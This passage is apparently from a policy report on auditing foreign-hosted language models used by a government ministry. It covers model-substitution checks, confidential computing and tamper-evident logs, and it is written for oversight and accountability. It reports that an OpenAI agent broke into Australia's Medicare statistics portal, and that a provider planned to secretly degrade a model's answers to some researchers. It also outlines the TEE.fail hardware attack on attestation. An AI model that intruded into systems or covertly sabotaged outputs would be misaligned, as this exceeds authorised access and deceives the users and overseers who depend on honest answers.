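A related method puts a hidden signature in the text. In Zhang, Sun and colleagues' *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), an auditor gives each model a secret list of words, which the model uses slightly more often in the summary of its reasoning. Anyone with the list can then check the summary for the signature. The method requires the provider's cooperation, and a pass verifies only the summary, because a different model could have written the answer.

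### Changes aimed at a few customers

These tests are designed to detect a provider that cuts costs on a large share of its traffic. A provider that altered a few chosen answers would almost certainly pass them. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* uses Claude Fable to show that such selective changes are technically possible. When Anthropic released Fable in June 2026, it stated in the system card that it would secretly weaken Fable's answers to people developing frontier AI models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes the card's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

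After an outcry, Anthropic made the safeguard visible. The company apologized within two days of the release, and Willison (2026) quotes the apology in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. The policy did not concern governments, and Anthropic had disclosed it, though not prominently. Forethought worries that a company could secretly use the same technique against one political party or one person.

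If 0.03% of answers were changed, auditors would need 10,000 random requests for a 95% chance of including even one of them. Requests for random numbers would never trigger such a change. The ministry's best chance is to run paired tests on its own sensitive subjects, from its own account, and compare the results with those from an account that the provider can't connect to any government. Forethought also wants companies to pledge not to make hidden changes, which would give employees clear grounds to report a breach, though it admits that pledges are weak protection.

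Visible changes can also spoil an audit if the routing record omits them. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when Fable's safeguards decline a request, the customer's software receives a normal response marked as a refusal and can retry the request on another Claude model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company's chat window will show a label naming the model that answered. But *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had answered.

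The routing record should take the model's name from the reply, because the model that answered may not be the one named in the request. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, already records which model produced each answer. Its automatic fallback works only on Anthropic's own service, so a ministry that buys Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft needs to test what happens there when Claude refuses a query.

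### Checking the machines that read the query

The owner of an ordinary server can read a query while the server processes it. Confidential computing prevents this by keeping the query in memory that the chip encrypts. The chip also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software it loaded. The ministry's gateway can check the attestation and refuse to send anything unless auditors have approved that version of the software.

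Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much confidential computing slowed eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. A well-configured system lost 1% to 3% of its speed, and a badly configured one lost 30% to 40%. They work for a company called Confidential.ai, and they assumed the security worked rather than testing it.

Purely mathematical alternatives are still far too slow. *OpenPcc* (2026) cites a system that computes on encrypted text and produces about 0.2 tokens a second, so a 400-token answer would take over half an hour. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* puts the slowdown from proving every answer mathematically at several orders of magnitude.

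Customers can already buy attested AI services. The Canadian company Cohere added one in September 2026 at no extra charge (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). Cohere's *Remote Attestation* says customers can check the software before they send any data. Kerner could not establish whether the check happens once, when the machine starts, or again for every request. The ministry should require a check for every request, because that covers a machine that restarts with different software.

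A valid attestation identifies the software a service is running, but doesn't show that the software is free of back doors. *Is private inference real yet?*, a review of several private inference services, found one whose approved software gave the operator remote access to the machine, which no check on the customer's side could prevent. Auditors therefore have to read the code, which some companies don't publish, though Cohere plans to.

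The hardware can also fail. SecurityWeek describes an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech put a device between a computer's processor and its memory and could then extract the keys that sign attestations. With those keys, an attacker can run AI work without any protection while the customer's check still passes. The attack needs physical access to the machine. A distant hacker wouldn't have that, but the ministry is mainly worried about the company that owns the building, or a government that can send someone into it.

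These checks also can't prove that a provider has deleted a query. A company can show that it erased one copy, but not that no other copy exists. The nearest thing to proof is attested software that never stores the text. With an ordinary service, the ministry has to rely on its contract and a right to inspect. It can learn a little more by planting queries that name an invented clinic. If a later model produces that name, someone kept the query, but if it doesn't, the query may still be stored.

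### Logs that show tampering

The ministry's own records need protection too, since an official who sent a patient file abroad might want to delete the entry. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a short fingerprint of the one before it. If anyone changes or removes an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. An insider with full control of the log could recalculate them all, so the ministry should regularly give the latest fingerprint to someone else for safekeeping.

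Bindschaedler and colleagues built such a log for AI agents. It added about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event, so the ministry's 10,000 daily queries would add about half a second of processing and five megabytes of storage a day. In tests on simulated work, it caught every altered, deleted or reordered entry without a false alarm. They store the fingerprints on a public blockchain, which costs $2.30 per 100,000 events, but accept that a trusted third party may be simpler where both sides have agreed on one. A national audit office would be suitable for that role.

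Checking the log takes little data, even after decades. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design in which a log of 80 million events needs a proof of only three kilobytes. The ministry would take 32 years to log that many queries.

Such a log protects only what the ministry put in it. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) point out that logs can list every call without giving the reason for choosing a provider or the authority behind the choice. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) proposes storing a receipt for each decision, with the policy that applied and the evidence for it. If the gateway sends a query only after the log confirms the receipt, a crash can't leave a foreign query unrecorded. An intruder who takes over the gateway can still write false entries from then on.

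### Who may read the log

A log of every query in full is a more tempting target than anything the gate leaks. In a year of 250 working days, the ministry's log would collect 125,000 sensitive queries in one place, while the original gate would take 50 years to send that many abroad. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves confidentiality out of its design and advises adding encryption and access controls, but these can also prevent auditors from reading the log. The EDPS lists inspection bodies among the possible recipients of its staff's data, but an inspector can't read GPT@EC's chats and so can't judge whether they should have gone to Microsoft.

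One solution is to split the key among the ministry, the audit office and the data protection authority, so that any two parts open the log. No single administrator can then read it, and losing one part doesn't lock everyone out. But the whole archive still exists, and any two holders can open all of it if they agree to or a court compels them.

In the log that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, each record has its own key, so an auditor investigating three events gets only those three keys and can't work out the rest. This protection fails if someone forces the operator to hand over the key to a whole batch, because that key opens every record in it.

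The ministry can avoid archiving the full text of most queries by keeping a sealed sample. It records basic facts about every query, such as the time, the model and the rule applied, but stores the full text of only 1,500 randomly chosen foreign-bound queries a day, encrypted, for the auditors. In 20 working days this gives them the 30,000 queries they need, and the store holds about 33 sensitive queries instead of the thousands in a full archive. The auditors have to control the random selection, or the ministry could leave out embarrassing queries. If a leak outside the sample is discovered later, the auditors can't read the query because its text wasn't kept.

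The ministry can also have a second local model read every foreign-bound query and record a verdict without keeping the text, much as GPT@EC's scanner checks chats for abuse as they pass. If this reviewer caught six of the ten daily leaks and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless queries, staff would have 97 queries to read each day instead of 9,130. The reviewer may miss the same things as the gate, so it should come from a different maker. No one can check its verdicts once the text is gone.

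These methods work best together because the automated reviewer covers all the traffic and the sealed sample shows how much the reviewer misses. Two key-holders have to agree before anyone opens the sample, and each record has its own key. The record of a formal decision still goes into the applicant's file, as the law may require. When the audit ends, the ministry destroys the sample's keys. This makes the stored text unreadable unless someone kept a copy of the keys, and the ministry will have to ask the public to trust that nobody did.

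## Who is responsible for a decision shaped by a foreign model

In an invented but realistic case, a woman applies to the health ministry for a mobility benefit, which the rules grant to anyone who can't walk 50 metres without severe pain. She can walk 60 metres, but she is in severe pain from the first few steps. The ministry refuses her claim because she can walk more than 50 metres.

An official signed the refusal letter, but two models had shaped it. The local model drafted a decision, which a checking program scored as poor. The local model then rewrote the case as a query for a foreign model, removing the applicant's name and her symptoms, which count as health data. The query was whether someone who can walk 60 metres meets the rule. The newest foreign model was busy, so an older one from the same company answered. Its answer was no, on the assumption that the person walked without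 pain. The local model based the refusal on that answer.

### Six places to ask for a reason

When the woman appeals, she or her lawyer could ask six people or organisations what happened.

| Who | What they know | What they can't tell her |
|---|---|---|
| The official | The letter and the file | Which model shaped the letter, and what someone had asked it |
| The ministry | Its rules and contracts | Which of its models handled this claim |
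| The platform operator, which runs the gateway | The time and length of each request | What the request contained |
| The router's author, a contractor | How the program scores drafts | The score this draft got, and the program's version that day |
| The cloud host | Which machines run the model | The query, which it never stored |
| The model's maker | The model's general weaknesses | Anything about this query, under zero data retention |

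All six may have done what they promised. Zero data retention protected the woman's privacy, but it also removed a copy of the question, which would have shown that the question didn't mention her pain. If the ministry kept no copy either, nobody can find the mistake.

The router makes it even harder to trace a decision to a model. A ministry with only one model would at least know which model had drafted the letter, but with a router it could be any of several. A court couldn't settle the matter by ordering the ministry to run the claim again, because the router might choose a different model, or the same model might give a different answer. Asking a model to explain its earlier answer doesn't help much either, because it can write a convincing reason that had nothing to do with that answer.

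An auditor who reviews many claims could miss a difference in refusal rates if the records don't show which model answered. Suppose the local model drafts 900 decisions a month on its own and 20% of them are refusals, while 35% of the 100 that involve the foreign model are refusals. The overall rate is 21.5%, which looks unremarkable. An auditor who knew which model had answered would see the difference and could investigate it. The router sends harder claims to the foreign model, which might explain the difference, so the auditor would have to compare similar claims.

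### What EU law requires, and from when

If the ministry is in the EU, article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects or affect people just as seriously. A refused benefit has a legal effect, but the ministry could reply that the decision was not solely automated because an official signed the letter. However, in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By analogy, a signature might not protect a ministry whose officials approve nearly everything the model drafts. To use this argument, the woman would need evidence of what the official did before signing.

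The EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which a person took part. It puts most of the relevant duties on the deployer, meaning the body that uses the system, which here is the ministry. Among the uses it classes as high-risk is judging whether people qualify for public benefits. (The ministry might argue that its tool only prepares the official's assessment, because the Act exempts some preparatory systems.) The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The ministry must:

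- give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it
- monitor the system, and suspend it if it appears to present a risk
- use only a system that is in the EU's register
- tell applicants that AI makes, or helps to make, decisions about them
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months

Article 26's duty to keep logs applies only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the platform operator or a foreign company holds the only log, the ministry could comply and still have no log to show a court. The ministry should therefore hold the log itself or have a contractual right to a copy.

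None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for benefit tools and other uses on the same list. Tools already in service by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A tool launched in November 2027 could therefore run for almost three years without these duties. A ministry that uses a router may replace the models behind a benefits tool several times a year, and it isn't clear whether a new model would count as a significant design change and end the exemption.

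Article 86 of the Act is the most useful article for the woman herself. It lets people seriously affected by such a decision obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" (RGPD, *Article 86*) of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, it came into force on 2 August 2026, and the July regulation did not change it. But the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027. If a woman is refused a benefit in December 2026, her right to an explanation may therefore exist in law but not cover any system, because none is yet classed as high-risk.

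She also has no claim under article 86 against the foreign company. The Act binds non-EU providers that sell in the EU, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, but Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* stresses that the deployer has the duty to explain. This is convenient for the woman, who can deal with her own ministry in her own language, but the ministry has to be able to explain work that it partly bought from someone else.

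An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the new right is unlikely to change much, because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with an older right under the GDPR. Its value will also depend on what counts as an explanation. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumers' organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively. A letter saying that "an AI system assisted the official" would fail that test, but one saying that the refusal rested only on the 60 metres would pass, because the woman would see that the ministry had ignored her pain.

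### Japan's chief AI officers

Japan, by contrast, names a responsible person in advance. Under the second version of its guideline on buying and using generative AI, approved on 12 June 2026, Japan expects every ministry to have a chief AI officer. According to the CADE Project's *Japan updates government guidelines for generative AI procurement and use*, this officer oversees the purchase, data, operation and risks of the ministry's AI systems.

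The officer and the people planning a project assess its risk with a standard tool. Digital Watch's *Japan strengthens generative AI procurement guidelines* reports that projects likely to be high-risk go to an advisory board with their aims, safeguards and plans for checking quality. Under such a rule, someone outside the health ministry could have asked what happens to symptoms when the local model rewrites a claim.

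This process examines whole projects, but the woman's problem arose in a single claim. A chief AI officer can defend the decision to buy a benefits tool without knowing why it failed one applicant. A router also makes the project harder to assess, because its behaviour depends on which models it can choose from. The ministry should list every permitted model in its report to the board, and report again when it adds one.

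### Whether a signature is enough

The usual answer is that a human stays responsible. The European Ombudsman holds staff fully responsible for anything they produce with GPT@EC. It also bans using the tool to decide cases or recommend outcomes, so the official would have to reach her own view of the woman's claim. The EDPS bans only decisions that are solely automated, so a model could recommend a refusal if an official then checked it. The Ombudsman's rule is safer for such cases, but it permits summaries, and a summary could also omit the woman's pain.

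The official can take responsibility only if she can notice a mistake. In this case she saw a well-written letter with a correct walking distance. To find the error, she would have needed to see the draft beside the rule, the claim form, the doctor's report and the question sent to the foreign model. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns companies that an organisation chart doesn't prove oversight. Proof would include the reviewer's name, her authority to decide, the events that require her to step in, and the procedure for escalating a problem.

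The official who signs the decisions also needs time to check them. Suppose a proper check takes 25 minutes and the ministry expects her to sign 40 decisions in a seven-hour day. She could properly check only about 17 of them. It would be unfair to hold her alone responsible for the other 23, since the ministry set the target.

Officials in Japan work under similar pressure when they use GENAI to prepare ministers' answers to parliament. SendTech Times' *Japan’s Gennai AI Push Tests Public-Sector Guardrails For Diet Answers* reports that staff revise the drafts and check the facts before a minister sees them. But the questions sometimes arrive at six or seven in the evening, and the work can continue late into the night, when people are more likely to miss mistakes.

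Evidence on whether officials defer to AI is mixed. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, and did not find that people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's. In one experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. These results count against the idea that officials trust computers blindly, but they don't show that officials catch bad advice, since people may trust experts too much as well. The advice in the experiments was also a prediction, and officials may find it harder to reject a finished letter that only needs a signature.

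The ministry could measure how much its own officials defer to drafts. It would invent 200 claims that should all succeed. Officials would get 100 with a draft that wrongly refuses the claim and 100 with no draft. If they refused eight claims without a draft and 30 with one, the drafts would have caused about 22 wrong refusals. The ministry could then repeat the test with a screen that shows the doctor's report before the draft.

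### Who should have the last word

*Final Authority in AI Governance* compares two accounts of who should have the final say over what an AI system may do. One favors the provider, because it understands its model best and is the first to see a dangerous ability. The other favors the body that acts, because it knows the circumstances and answers for the result. The paper scores both on six criteria. The provider does better only at noticing dangerous new abilities. The acting body does better at knowing the context, bearing the consequences, keeping a usable record, working with several suppliers, and not concentrating power in a few companies.

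The paper warns of "authority without consequence", where a company controls a decision and someone else bears the consequences. It cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of technology chiefs said they were accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control. It found no official guidance from the EU, the US, Singapore, Japan or Canada that gives the provider sole authority over what a customer does, though the EU's comes closest. The paper's scoring favours its author's own method for recording and approving AI actions, but its argument doesn't depend on that method.

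One objection is that ministries vary in skill, while a good provider could apply the same careful rules everywhere. The paper accepts that providers can set minimum safeguards and should be able to withhold a model that could cause a catastrophe. A foreign company could therefore reasonably stop its model from advising on dangerous viruses, but no uniform rule can settle how much pain counts as severe under the ministry's rules.

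The second account gives authority to whoever bears the consequences, which is a bigger problem for governments than for businesses. A company that approves a bad action usually loses money, but when the ministry wrongly refuses a claim, it saves money and the woman loses her benefit. The argument against leaving the decision to the provider therefore also counts against leaving it entirely to the ministry. An independent tribunal has to be able to overturn the refusal, and it needs the records to do so.

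### Letting the foreign model propose and a local program act

The ministry can build part of this division into its software. In He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, an AI agent may propose an action but never has the passwords to carry it out. Only a program under the institution's control can do that. The paper is about agents that manage computer systems, for example by changing a firewall, but its steps would also work for benefit payments:

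1. The agent proposes stopping the payments on a claim.
2. Local software turns the proposal into a precise form, which states what will change, under what conditions, and how to undo it.
3. It collects the evidence and takes a digital fingerprint of it.
4. It scores the possible harm, and the score determines which checks the proposal needs, such as an official's approval.
5. If the proposal passes, the software issues a signed certificate that is valid for a short time and for that action only.
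6. Just before acting, a separate local program checks the certificate again, along with the current rules and facts.

The last step would catch changes that an ordinary signature misses. If the applicant sends in a new medical report after an official approves the proposal, the facts would no longer match the fingerprint and the program would not act. Each approval also applies to only one form and one set of evidence, so nobody can reuse it for another claim.

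The harm score would need changing for this job. It adds up how many things the action affects, how much extra access it needs, how sensitive the data is, how hard the action is to undo, and how uncertain the evidence is. Stopping one person's payments affects only one record and needs no extra access, so weights designed for computer networks might rate it as minor even if it leaves that person unable to pay her rent.

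He and Yu have tested only a small prototype, with 500 sample actions and 2,500 attempts to get them approved. They describe the results as preliminary measurements of feasibility. The measures included speed, whether the software chose the right checks, and whether someone could reconstruct a decision afterwards. The trial did not involve a foreign model, benefit claims or real officials.

The design would not have prevented the refusal of the woman's claim. It stops an agent from acting without permission, but here an official gave permission on the basis of a bad draft, and the local program would have carried out the refusal correctly. It also can't detect false evidence from a trusted source. Its main benefit for accountability is a reliable record of who authorised what, and on which facts.

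### When the provider is the first to know

Sometimes only the foreign company can discover that something went wrong. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline from documents tabled in parliament.

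| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent got into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia noticed the email | 84 |
| 15 September | It confirmed the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office heard about it | 92 |

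(ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) quotes the prime minister as dating the breach to 18 July, but Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, also puts it in June.)

This case is relevant because the Australian government depended on OpenAI to tell it what the agent had done. ABC News reports that the government wasn't confident it knew until OpenAI briefed officials on 22 September. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached personal information. No Australian official had sent the agent a query, so the incident wasn't a failure of routing.

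Notice can also arrive after a government has deleted its own records. The Ombudsman's pilot keeps chats for 90 days. A log kept for that long would have lost its 19 June entries on 17 September, a week after OpenAI's email and two days before the prime minister's office knew of it. The AI Act's six-month minimum would have been long enough.

OpenAI caused most of the delay, but governments can be slow too. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 data breaches that Services Australia reported to the privacy regulator over seven years. The agency reported 71% of them at least 50 days after learning of them.

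Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to inform the provider immediately of a serious incident. The ministry's contract should also require the provider to report a suspected fault to the ministry within, say, three days, both by email and to a named duty officer. The report should identify the model version and the dates affected so that the ministry can search its own records.

### What the routing record has to contain

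A routing record for a formal decision needs enough detail for a reader to answer the questions that the six people and organisations in the woman's case couldn't.

| What someone needs to find out | What the record must contain |
|---|---|
| Did AI play a part? | The claim number, and the date the ministry told the applicant |
| What did the model know? | The exact text each model received, including attached documents and hidden instructions, and a local list of what the rewriting removed |
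| Which model answered? | The model's name and version as given in the reply, its host and country, and any failed attempts |
| Why that model? | The gate's result, the score of the local draft, and the version of every rule and program involved |
| What did it advise? | The full answer before anyone edited it |
| What did the official check? | The documents she opened, the changes she made, and her reasons in her own words |
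| Who let the decision take effect? | The official's name and authority, and the certificate if a local program acted |
| Which other decisions might be wrong? | A searchable link from each model version to every claim it influenced |

Software can fill in nearly all of this automatically, but the official has to write her own reasons, which might take two minutes per decision. That would add 80 minutes to her day if she did it for all 40 decisions, or 16 minutes if the ministry required reasons only for refusals and a fifth of decisions were refusals. Her reasons are worth the time because they have to make sense without the model, and an official who can't say which rule and which evidence justify a refusal shouldn't sign it.

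The record would contain medical details, so it needs the same protection as the auditors' sealed samples until every appeal deadline has passed.

With such a record, a tribunal could compare the woman's form with the query sent to the foreign model, see that the query left out her pain, and overturn the refusal. The ministry could then search for every other claim in which the local model had removed a symptom that the rules depend on.
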